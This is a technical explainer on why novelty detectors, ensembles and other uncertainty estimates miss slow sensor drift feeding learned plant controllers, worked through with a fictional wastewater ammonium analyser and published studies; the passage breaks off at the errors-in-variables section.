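# Why Out-of-Distribution and Uncertainty Detectors Miss Slow Sensor Drift

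## What are slow sensor drift and the detectors meant to catch it?

Sensor drift is a slow change in an instrument's readings that doesn't come from a change in the quantity it measures. For example, as dirt builds up on a probe or a membrane ages, the reading moves a little further from the true value each day. Each reading is still one that a healthy instrument could have produced.

Plants have long dealt with drift by cleaning and recalibrating their instruments and by watching statistical charts. Newer software now uses the same instruments' readings. It includes controllers that engineers fit to data, and detectors that raise an alarm when incoming data look unlike the data a model was trained on. Whether such a detector catches a drifting sensor depends largely on how big the error is compared with the ordinary variation of the process. An error can be large for the instrument, and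 large enough to make a controller respond wrongly, but still small compared with that variation.

### Learned controllers and their inputs

A learned controller gets its policy (the rule that turns measurements into actions) or its process model from data. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn a higher reward. Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, trained a policy this way for a tank in which bacteria turn sewage sludge into biogas. They used 2.7 years of operation simulated with a digital twin, a computer model calibrated to the real plant.

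Other learned controllers fit forecasting models and use an optimiser to choose actions. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, studied one that the water company Veolia has rolled out across more than 200 French wastewater plants. It controls aeration, which blows air into tanks so that bacteria can break down pollutants. Its inputs include flow rates, dissolved oxygen or redox potential (a measure of how oxidising the water is), manual measurements of pollutants, weather forecasts and electricity tariffs. It outputs setpoints for the plant's existing automation.

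Too little air can make a plant exceed its discharge limits, while too much mostly wastes electricity, so operators using fixed rules supply extra air as a safety margin. Electricity use fell by 5.4% at plants fully controlled by the learned system. Abitbol and colleagues model this saving as coming from a smaller margin, which better forecasts make possible. A smaller margin also leaves less room for error when a measurement is too low.

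A trained policy has no guaranteed behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, and it can keep issuing actions while its performance falls. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give this as the reason to attach a detector, since a timely alarm lets the system hand over to a safe controller or a person. They add that a controller, unlike an image classifier, affects its own later inputs because its actions change the process.

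In *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors*, Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2025) simulated a Romanian plant serving about 414,000 people, with conventional feedback controllers rather than learned ones. When the nitrate and nitrite sensor drifted downwards, the plant's energy demand rose from 18,321 to 20,096 kWh a day, almost 10%, although the treated water got somewhat cleaner. When the sensor drifted upwards instead, energy use fell and the water got worse.

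The damage can also be slight. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026) reports a simulated building in which the share of mismatched control actions rose from 1.2% without drift to 7.0% at eight times the nominal drift. None of the 48 combinations of policy and fault condition crossed the study's preset limits for material harm. A missed drift therefore doesn't always cause an accident, and its effect depends on the process and on how steeply the policy responds to the drifting input.

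Designers may not discover the problem before deployment. *Adding realism to simulated measurements and actuators* notes that simulations for developing wastewater control strategies often leave out sensor faults, though these are a well-known obstacle at full-scale plants. A policy trained only in such a simulation encounters no faulty sensors during training.

### Bias, drift, stuck values and incipient faults

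The standard fault types are short formulas. A bias is a constant error:

reading = true value + b

In a drift, the error b grows with time. The usual model is a straight ramp that starts at time t₀ and has a rate r:

reading = true value + r·(t − t₀)

A stuck value ignores the measured quantity altogether:

reading = c, where c is a constant

PHM Society's *Industrial Track Diagnostic Problem Descriptions* (2010), written for a contest in diagnosing faults in an aircraft power system, uses these three forms and requires the stuck constant to lie within the sensor's range. It labels drift "incipient", meaning that the fault starts too small to notice and grows. In the contest, the right response to a drift depended on how far the value would have drifted by the end of the mission, so the same slope could be harmless on a short flight and a reason to abort a long one.

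A stuck value can be more plausible than any drift. Luca and colleagues froze their sensor at 0.01 mg/L, the setpoint of the control loop. The controller then registered no error to correct, whatever the water contained, and this fault led to the highest energy demand of the five they simulated. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* that a channel can stay biased or stuck "while still looking plausible". They found that forecasting models with low error on clean data could degrade sharply when given such faults, so good accuracy in normal operation is poor evidence of how a model will handle a faulty input.

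Real drift is more complicated than a ramp. In *Functional behaviour and microscopic analysis of ammonium sensors subject to fouling*, Cecconi, Reifsnyder and colleagues (2020) put two ammonium sensors side by side in the aeration tank of an American plant. In each of three 20-day trials, they cleaned one sensor twice a week and left the other alone. The uncleaned sensor's reading fell by about 0.11 mg/L a day. The reading of a regularly cleaned sensor, which they checked against laboratory samples over four months, fell by about 0.01 mg/L a day. After roughly a week, fouling also slowed the sensor's response, which the ramp formula leaves out.

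Official definitions of drift differ slightly. In Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *drift* (2001) is a change in an instrument's indication that is "generally slow, continuous, not necessarily in the same direction" and unrelated to any change in the measurand, the quantity being measured. JCGM's *instrumental drift*, from the international vocabulary of metrology, is narrower. It ties the change to the instrument's own properties and also excludes the effects of any recognised influence quantity, a condition other than the measurand that affects the reading.

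Ammonium probes illustrate the difference between the two definitions. Their electrodes also respond to other positive ions in the water, and *ISE-ammonium sensors in WRRFs* (2019) reports errors of 40% from such interference at low concentrations. If those other ions slowly became more common, the resulting error would count as drift under the IEC's wording but not under the metrologists'. The distinction hardly matters for a controller, because the reading is wrong either way, so the IEC's wording is more useful.

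Eydam, Furtner and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants*, object that every existing definition leaves out some kind of drift. The IEC definition and a German industry recommendation on self-diagnosing field devices cover only equipment drift. A third definition, from the literature on data-driven process models, separates process drift from sensor drift but omits actuators such as valves. The paper instead defines process drift as an unacceptable, unforeseen variation of critical process parameters from the operating point, and equipment drift as an unacceptable, unforeseen variation in how a measuring or control device works. In both cases the variation must also last for an unacceptable time.

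The objection is fair, since a plant can have both at once and the two are easy to confuse. But because this definition requires the error to be "unacceptable", an error is not yet a drift while it is still within tolerance, which is when early detection has to happen. The IEC's definition has no tolerance, so a drift counts as one from the day it starts.

Machine-learning papers also use "drift" for other things. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, "gradual drift" is a slow change in the process (the dynamics of a simulated lunar lander) while the sensors work correctly.

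### The families of detectors

A novelty detector, or out-of-distribution detector, scores how unlike the training data an input is. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the vector of current measurements, μ is the training mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. With a single measurement, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Other novelty detectors estimate the density of the training data by centring a small bump on every training point and adding up the bumps. They give a high score to inputs where the total is low.

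Predictive uncertainty is a model's own estimate of how far off its output may be. A popular way to estimate it is to train several models on resampled versions of the data and compare their outputs for each new input. The variance among those outputs is called ensemble disagreement. The models should agree where they had plenty of training data and diverge where they had little. Mittag and colleagues caution that disagreement is not in itself a calibrated probability of a fault.

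A reconstruction model learns to reproduce its input. It is usually an autoencoder, a neural network that typically compresses the measurements into a few numbers and then rebuilds them. Its score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, on the theory that a network trained only on normal data will rebuild abnormal data badly.

Chemical engineers have used a linear version of this for decades. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few directions along which the measurements vary together. The T² statistic is the scaled distance from the training mean within those directions, and the SPE statistic (squared prediction error, also called Q) is the squared length of the part of a measurement that the directions cannot reproduce. In Luca and colleagues' model, eight directions accounted for almost 99% of the variance in about twenty process variables.

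Many methods compute a residual, the measured value minus the value that a model predicts, and raise an alarm when it is too large. The model might be a set of physical equations or a network that forecasts the next measurement from the current one and the controller's action.

The detectors described so far usually score one sample, or one short window, and then forget it. Accumulating charts carry evidence forward. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart for an upward shift keeps a running total:

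gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the monitored value, ν is its normal mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. To detect a fall in the reading, the same sum uses the deviations with their sign reversed. The EWMA chart instead tracks an exponentially weighted moving average, zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, where a small λ gives more weight to older values.

### Thresholds, power, AUROC and delay

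A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which engineers commonly set at a high percentile of the scores on clean data. A threshold at the 99th percentile gives a false alarm on 1% of normal samples. If the samples are independent, the mean number of samples until a false alarm, called the average run length without a fault, is 100. A monitor that runs once a day would then give a false alarm about every three months, but one that runs every 15 minutes would give about one a day, and operators will soon stop reading the alarms.

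A detector's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a fault of a given size is present. Raising the alarm threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the power. A detector has no single power against a slow drift, because the size of the error keeps changing, so it is more useful to plot power against error size.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, because it needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a faulty sample scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most faults when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose normal and faulty scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 1% false alarms catches only 37% of the faulty samples.

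AUROC is also an awkward measure for a fault that grows. Mittag and colleagues follow the natural convention of labeling every time step after the onset as anomalous, but the first steps of a ramp barely differ from normal operation. The resulting score averages over sensor errors of very different sizes and depends on how long the ramp runs in the test.

Detection delay is the time from the onset of a fault to the first alarm after it. For a steady drift, the delay multiplied by the drift rate is the sensor's error at the moment of the alarm. Benchmarks also need a rule for faults that never trigger an alarm. Mittag and colleagues count the delay for these faults as the time from onset to the end of the run. This caps the delay, so in a short test, a detector that can't detect the fault can look like one that detects it late.

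### A constructed example: the ammonium analyser

Take a wastewater plant in which an ammonium analyser feeds a learned aeration policy. The plant is fictional and its numbers are round.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Mean of the training readings | 25 mg/L |
| Standard deviation of the training readings | 5 mg/L |
| Instrument noise (standard deviation) | 0.5 mg/L |
| Drift rate | 0.1 mg/L a day, downwards |
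| Error after 30 days | 3 mg/L too low |
| Correlation of ammonium with a second signal | 0.95 |
| Sampling | one independent sample a day |

After 30 days the error is six times the instrument noise, and anyone who tested the analyser in a solution of known concentration would notice it immediately. But the error is only 0.6 standard deviations of the training data, because the plant's ammonium routinely changes by more than that from one day to the next. When the water contains 25 mg/L, the analyser now reads 22. That value was very common in training, and the policy supplies the amount of air appropriate for 22 mg/L.

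The ramp also barely changes the spread of the readings. VTNSI's *Drift Fault*, a documentation page on simulating such faults, notes that drift changes a signal's variance as well as its mean, but here it raises the standard deviation over the 30 days only from 5 to about 5.07 mg/L.

The second signal comes from a separate instrument that works properly. Someone who knows its value can predict the ammonium reading with a standard deviation of 1.56 mg/L (5 × √(1 − 0.95²)) instead of 5 mg/L.

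The drift rate is realistic for a neglected sensor. It is close to the 0.11 mg/L a day that Cecconi and colleagues measured, though their runs stopped at 20 days. It is about ten times too fast for a sensor that staff clean twice a week. An error of 0.6 standard deviations is also within the range that Windmann and colleagues test, which goes up to 0.75. The noise figure of 0.5 mg/L favors the detectors because it is 2% of the mean reading, whereas *ISE-ammonium sensors in WRRFs* gives a sensor precision of 5%.

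This calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the analyser provides one independent sample a day. Real analysers report every few minutes, but neighbouring readings are so alike that they add much less evidence than the same number of independent readings would. The second is that the policy's mistakes do not affect the true ammonium level, as would be the case if the analyser were upstream of the aerated tanks.

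## Why does a wrong but plausible reading pass a novelty detector?

A novelty detector has no access to the true value, so it can measure how unusual a reading is but not how wrong it is. On day 30 of the ammonium example, the water contains 25 mg/L, but the detector receives only the sensor's reading of 22 mg/L, which is a common value.

The error can even make a reading look more normal. When the water contains 30 mg/L, the drifted analyser reads 27, which is closer to the training mean of 25. This happens whenever the true value is above 26.5 mg/L, which is the case on about 38% of days.

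### The overlap of healthy and drifted readings

A reading's distance from the training mean, in standard deviations, is z = (reading − 25)/5. For healthy readings, z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Once the error is 3 mg/L, z for drifted readings follows the same curve shifted to a mean of −0.6. The two curves share 76% of their area.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, identifies the best possible test for telling two known distributions apart. For a given false alarm rate, no test catches more faults than one that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is high. This ratio is how many times more probable the reading is under the fault than in normal operation. Here it is

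p(z | drifted) / p(z | healthy) = exp(−0.6z − 0.18)

The ratio grows as the reading falls, so the best test raises an alarm on any reading below some threshold. For 1% false alarms, the threshold is z = −2.326, or 13.4 mg/L. Writing Φ(a) for the share of a standard bell curve below a, the share of drifted readings that the test catches is

Φ(−2.326 + 0.6) = Φ(−1.726) = 0.042

That is about 4%. The difference between a healthy and a drifted reading has mean 0.6 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(0.6/√2) = Φ(0.424) = 0.66. Over the 30 days of the ramp, at one reading a day, this test gives 0.7 alarms on average, compared with 0.3 for a healthy analyser.

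This test also has an unfair advantage, because whoever set it up knew that the drift would be downwards. A detector built without a particular fault in mind usually scores the distance from the mean in either direction. Its 1% threshold is then 2.576 standard deviations on each side, and it catches

Φ(−2.576 + 0.6) + Φ(−2.576 − 0.6) = 0.0241 + 0.0007 = 0.025

The detector's AUROC is the probability that a drifted reading lies further from the healthy mean than a healthy reading does. Let X be a healthy reading and Y a drifted one, both measured in standard deviations from that mean. Y is further away when Y² > X², which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. The two are independent because X and Y have equal variances, and each is negative with probability 0.664, by the calculation above. The AUROC is therefore 0.664² + 0.336² = 0.55, barely above chance.

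### Distance, kernel density and generative models

With one input, the squared Mahalanobis distance is z². With enough data, a kernel density estimate, which adds up a bump centered on each training point, peaks near 25 and falls away on both sides, so it ranks readings in the same order as the distance. A deep generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data, would also rank them in this order if it learned the distribution perfectly. All three scores then have an AUROC of 0.55.

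A detector can improve when its model describes the normal data less accurately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with normal data centred on 0 and novel data centred on 2. A model centred on 0 describes the normal data best, but the detector improves as the model's centre moves towards minus infinity. In the ammonium example, the equivalent mistake is to centre the model far above 25 mg/L. Lower readings then always get lower densities, and the AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.66.

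A wrong but plausible reading passes because the detector relies on a density p(x), which measures how common a reading is in normal operation. Whether the reading came from a fault depends on the ratio p(x | fault)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. Zhang and Wischik likewise argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled method. Using it requires someone to specify what the fault looks like.

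Another weakness of density is that it depends on how the data are expressed, as *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows. If each ammonium reading is replaced by its percentile in the training data, no information is lost, but every percentile is equally common, so all readings have the same density and the detector cannot rank them. The paper also points out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a bell curve. Using the region centred on the mean is a convention, and it is worse for detecting downward drift than a region that excludes only low readings.

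Deep generative models have also failed on data that look nothing like their training set. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses models that were trained on photographs of animals and vehicles but gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. It attributes this to errors in the learned density, since a collection of animal and vehicle photographs would not contain house numbers. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that normalizing flows, one family of such models, learn local correlations between pixels. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the difficulty would remain even with a perfect density. The disagreement is unresolved for images, but it doesn't affect the analyser, because 22 mg/L really is a common reading.

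### Scoring several inputs together

Scoring signals jointly helps much more than using a better density model. An ammonium reading of 15 mg/L is only two standard deviations from the mean, so it passes on its own. Suppose a second signal, which has a correlation of 0.95 with ammonium, is at its mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair is then 2²/(1 − 0.95²) = 41, far above the 1% limit of 9.2 for two inputs. The distance is large because this combination almost never occurs in the training data, even though each value is ordinary.

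The second signal leaves variation with a standard deviation of 1.56 mg/L unexplained, so the drift of 3 mg/L is a shift of 1.92 standard deviations instead of 0.6. The table gives the results at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column gives the error at which each score flags half of the readings, and how long the analyser takes to reach that error.

| Score | AUROC at 3 mg/L | Caught at 3 mg/L | Error for half caught |
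| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ammonium, distance from the mean | 0.55 | 2.5% | 12.9 mg/L (129 days) |
| Ammonium, low readings only | 0.66 | 4.2% | 11.6 mg/L (116 days) |
| Both signals, Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 18% | 4.5 mg/L (45 days) |
| Both signals, best test for a downward drift | 0.91 | 34% | 3.6 mg/L (36 days) |

These two signals follow a joint bell curve, so a perfect kernel density or generative model would rank the pairs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. If real signals have a curved relationship, a flexible model could detect unusual combinations that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

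The gain depends on the second instrument staying healthy. If both signals drift down by 0.6 standard deviations, as can happen when two probes foul in the same tank, the pair still looks consistent and the catch rate falls to about 2%. Irrelevant inputs also reduce the gain. Adding 18 healthy signals unrelated to ammonium raises the 1% limit on the squared distance from 9.2 to 37.6 to allow for their variation. The detector then catches about 4% of the drifted readings instead of 18%.

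Li and colleagues found both problems in image classifiers. Many detectors measure distance between a network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. To estimate how well those features could distinguish normal images from novel ones, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on examples of both, for each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On the harder sets of novel images, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. They treat the gap, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, as error that no detector using those features can remove. The largest network they tried still had a gap of more than 5%.

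A nonlinear classifier might do better than the oracle, so the gap is an estimate, not a strict bound. For the analyser, the exact calculation gives a gap of 0.34 with ammonium alone and 0.09 with both signals.

Irrelevant features also made the image detectors much worse. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated normal from novel images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the novel images, and the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others. In a smaller test, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats because it had never needed to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. A policy network's features may similarly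 omit whatever would reveal a bad sensor, since its training rewards good control.

One remedy is to train the detector on examples of the fault. Li and colleagues tried this by giving a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra class made of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters or mice. Sensor drift is easier to specify than an unknown animal, because an engineer can subtract a ramp from old data. But without a second signal, knowing the drift's shape raises the catch rate only from 2.5% to 4.2%, as the table shows.

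### Stuck values

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart-home sensors, notes that a sensor can stick at a value inside or outside its normal range. If the ammonium analyser sticks at 25 mg/L, its distance from the mean is zero, the lowest score possible. Every healthy reading scores higher, so the AUROC is 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If it sticks at 22 mg/L, the AUROC is 0.45.

A single reading can't reveal this fault, because the sign of it is a lack of variation between readings. For ten independent healthy readings, the sum of the squared distances averages 10 and is below 2 less than once in 250 windows. If the analyser is stuck at 25, the sum is exactly 0. A detector that raises alarms only on high scores will treat this window as normal, so it also needs a lower limit.

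Li and colleagues use the term typicality to discuss the same puzzle, in which the point of highest density can be one that almost never occurs. They warn that the result depends on the choice of summary statistic. For example, the stuck window has a typical average but a very atypical sum of squares.

A simpler approach is to check directly for repeated readings. The method in Klymenko (2026), *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, flags a sensor after six identical readings in a row. In simulations of a tank and a heated vessel, it attributed at least 99% of the stuck values it detected to the instrument. The method turns this check off for sensors with coarse steps, whose healthy readings often repeat. QARTOD, a US programme for quality control of ocean measurements, lists a flat line test as "strongly recommended" in its dissolved-oxygen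 manual.

A detector that compares windows of data can miss a fault that is already in its training data. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of CPS Using a Statistical Method*, a 2017 paper on the logs of computer-controlled physical systems, looked for outliers among windows of log entries. When many sensor readings were all zero, they formed a dense cluster and the method classified them as normal. A flat line test avoids this problem but doesn't help with drift, because a drifting analyser still follows changes in the water.

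### What the learnability theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no score computed from a single input can detect every change in distribution, even if its designer knows the normal distribution exactly. Some other distribution always produces the same scores, so the detector does no better than chance at telling the two apart. For example, a detector might score each reading by its distance from a mean of 25 mg/L. If a faulty analyser reported every value below 25 as equally far above it, the scores would not change. Zhang and colleagues also proved that every test makes some errors when the normal and novel distributions overlap.

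In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly whether an algorithm that trains only on normal data can approach the best detector available, whatever the novel data are. They measured success by risk, the expected loss on a mixture of normal and novel inputs. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk of any rule in its class as the training data grow.

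The result for overlapping distributions assumes that the share of novel inputs is unknown, and that the class of detection rules contains one with essentially no error on normal data and another with essentially no error on novel data. The rules "always normal" and "always novel" satisfy the second assumption. The training data look the same whether faults are rare or common, so the algorithm has to choose one rule for every case. Where the distributions overlap, no single rule has essentially no error on both normal and novel data, so detection isn't learnable.

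For ammonium, the alarm threshold that gives the fewest mistakes depends on how many readings come from the drifted analyser. If half do, the best rule raises an alarm below 23.5 mg/L. If only 1% do, the best threshold is about −15 mg/L. Concentrations can't be negative, so that rule never raises an alarm.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection isn't learnable over all possible pairs of normal and novel distributions for any class of detectors that can divide inputs into normal and novel in more than one way. They prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common faults are. Detection is hard in that case because the novel distribution isn't known in advance. For example, ranking low readings as most suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.66 for a downward drift but 0.34 for an upward one. For an equal mixture of both, the best ranking is by distance from the mean, which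 gives 0.55.

Fang and colleagues show that even when normal and novel inputs don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable under risk if the rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can label any given input novel, and can accept infinitely many inputs as normal. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend this result to algorithms with no restriction on their rules. They also find that a lack of overlap alone doesn't guarantee success even when the required amount of training data can depend on the distribution (non-uniform learnability).

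They also show that detection is learnable in this weaker sense if a known minimum gap separates the normal and novel inputs. The algorithm draws a ball with that gap as its radius around each training point and treats everything outside the balls as novel. Detection is also learnable without a minimum gap if the two sets don't overlap and one of the densities is smooth enough (Hölder continuous, with known constants).

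None of these theorems gives the share of drifted readings that a particular detector will miss. They describe the worst case over whole families of distributions, and they cover only detection from one input at a time, so they don't rule out monitors that accumulate evidence. A detector may also be of little use even when detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri fix the share of novel inputs in advance, and under their definition detection can be learnable even with overlap, because an algorithm only has to approach the lowest achievable risk. An algorithm could learn the best test for the ammonium analyser perfectly and still catch 4% of the drifted readings. The overlap calculation is therefore stronger evidence about this fault than the theorems are.

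### The record on large shifts

Novelty detectors have produced good results. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each kind of novel image moved the detectors' scores clearly away from normal, and AUROC was high for all of them. Despite their criticism, Li and colleagues found that methods combining features with the network's outputs work well on images of textures, which differ greatly from the training photographs. Fang and colleagues' theory also supports detection when novel images have clearly different content and style.

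Large sensor faults are also easy to detect. If a broken cable makes the ammonium analyser read 0 mg/L, the reading is five standard deviations from the mean, and any of the scores above would catch it. With the second signal, the detector also catches a sudden jump to 15 mg/L that breaks the usual relationship between the two signals.

A slow drift has no such gap, because its error starts at zero and passes through every small value. Averaging would help. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults*, a 2020 paper on moving-average control charts, notes that averaging W independent readings divides their covariance by W. But a detector that scores each reading separately can't detect the drift until the error itself has grown. With both signals, the Mahalanobis distance flags half of the readings once the error reaches 4.5 mg/L, after 45 days. The error would take more than a year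 to get that large at the rate of 0.01 mg/L a day that Cecconi and colleagues measured on a regularly cleaned sensor.

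## Why do ensembles and predictive uncertainty stay confident on a drifted input?

A model's predictive uncertainty can stay low when a sensor goes wrong. On day 30 of the ammonium example, the analyser reads 22 mg/L instead of 25, but the model's uncertainty about how much air to supply is low because its training data include many readings near 22.

### Noise in the data and lack of data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise. Two days with the same ammonium reading may need different amounts of air, and collecting more data won't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

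Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, estimate both with an ensemble in which each network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ²:

aleatoric ≈ average of σₘ²

epistemic ≈ average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

Here μ̄ is the average of the networks' means, so the epistemic part is the ensemble disagreement. They trained ten networks on noisy samples of y = x³ with x between −2 and 2, and the epistemic estimate rose only outside that range. If a faulty sensor reports x = 1 when the true value is 1.5, the correct output is about 3.4, but the networks predict about 1. Their predictions agree because they had plenty of training data near 1. The aleatoric estimate doesn't help either, since it describes scatter in the training data, not an error that began later.

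One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train a deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that this disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so it helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if the networks happen to diverge on them. If the networks converge to similar solutions, the ensemble reports low uncertainty even when their shared answer is wrong.

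Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and this method also does so at prediction time. It runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System* (2026) warns that this spread may be too small far from the training data.

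A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, with a kernel function k that defines similarity. Its variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

where K holds the similarities among the training inputs, kₓ holds their similarities to x, and σ² is the noise variance. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends only on where x lies relative to the training inputs.

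All three methods assume the reading is correct. Every network in the ensemble and every dropout pass receives the same 22 mg/L reading, so they all share its error, which adds nothing to the spread of their predictions.

### How a drift can lower the variance

Linear regression shows this exactly. Suppose a model predicts the air demand y from the ammonium reading x with a straight line fitted to n training points. The fitted line can be written as

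ŷ(x) = ȳ + b(x − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the training means and b is the slope. If the noise in y has variance s², then ȳ has variance s²/n and b has variance s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the training inputs from x̄. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so the epistemic variance of the prediction is

s²(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

For the ammonium data, x̄ is 25 mg/L and Sxx is about 25n, because the standard deviation is 5 mg/L. The variance then simplifies to (s²/n)(1 + z²), where z is the reading's distance from the mean in standard deviations.

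Suppose the water contains 32 mg/L and the analyser reads 29. A correct reading would give 1 + 1.4² = 2.96 units of s²/n, but the drifted reading gives 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, which is 45% less. The model is more confident because the drift moved the reading towards the training mean.

On the other side of the mean, the error raises the variance. If the water contains 18 mg/L and the analyser reads 15, the variance rises by 69%. Averaged over all days, the variance is 18% higher with an error of 3 mg/L than without one, but ordinary changes in ammonium move it far more. The variance depends only on z², so it ranks readings exactly as the distance from the mean does. It therefore has the same AUROC of 0.55 and, at 1% false alarms, catches the same 2.5% of drifted readings.

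The variance is also far too small to reflect the error. Suppose there are 365 training points, and s equals the effect of a 2 mg/L change in ammonium. For the reading of 29, the epistemic standard deviation is equivalent to 0.13 mg/L of ammonium, while the actual error is 3 mg/L. Adding the noise variance s² widens the band, but the drift changes the total variance by less than half a percent.

Conformal prediction is commonly used to correct uncertainty bands that are too narrow, by widening them until they cover the right share of held-out data. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) applies it to Monte Carlo dropout. But conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that the held-out data and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a sensor that started drifting after calibration breaks this assumption.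 *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which discusses automated experiments, therefore advises that drift "must be detected from measurements, not inferred from an optimizer's confidence", and recommends measuring reference materials regularly.

### More data and larger models

More training data reduces the epistemic variance in proportion to 1/n, but the output error caused by the drift stays at 3b. Li and colleagues similarly argue that epistemic uncertainty in image classifiers can't be the same thing as novelty, because unlimited training data would eliminate the uncertainty everywhere, yet novel images would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection of novel images got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

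Linear regression doesn't show the same decline, because more data shrinks every variance by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the readings unchanged. An alarm set at a percentile of clean scores would perform as before, while one set at a fixed variance would gradually stop going off.

Detection improved only slowly with model size. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes and training histories, and even the best of six detection scores stayed below their oracle, the classifier that had seen examples of the novel images. In a separate test of 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, uncertainty scores accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average. They explain that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is correct, so it can be low for an image that belongs to none of them. A larger model is even less likely to help with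 a lone ammonium sensor, because a reading of 22 mg/L doesn't show whether the sensor has drifted.

Confidence can also grow during operation. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and Li (2026) simulated a slowly drifting instrument that repeatedly measured a constant quantity. Their statistical model assumed no drift. As data accumulated, the model's uncertainty shrank while its error grew. In a control run without drift, both shrank.

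The ammonium analyser would behave the same way if someone measured a 25 mg/L solution with it every day and averaged the results. After 30 days the average would be 1.55 mg/L too low, with a calculated standard error of 0.09 mg/L. After 60 days it would be 3.05 mg/L too low, with a calculated standard error of 0.06 mg/L.

Zhang and Li conclude that no internal check can reveal such an error. This is true by definition for a drift that can't be identified from any stretch of data, but it's too strong for a steady ramp in readings of a quantity known to be constant. Over the 30 days, the readings of the 25 mg/L solution would scatter by 1.0 mg/L instead of the expected 0.5 and show a clear trend. Zhang and Li's own real example, a drift in the average colour of stars in a sky survey, comes from a trend test. The ramp is harder to see in the plant because the true ammonium level varies so much.

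A model's uncertainty can shrink on shifted inputs even when the sensor works. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026) simulated boats that used a model's uncertainty to choose where to measure an oil spill. Choosing locations this way moved the observations away from the training distribution. The deep ensembles' average uncertainty fell while their error grew, even in places the boats had already measured.

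### Modelling the input error

An errors-in-variables model treats the reading as an imperfect measurement of an unknown true input. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, write it as

x = ζ + εₓ, y = f(ζ) + ε_y

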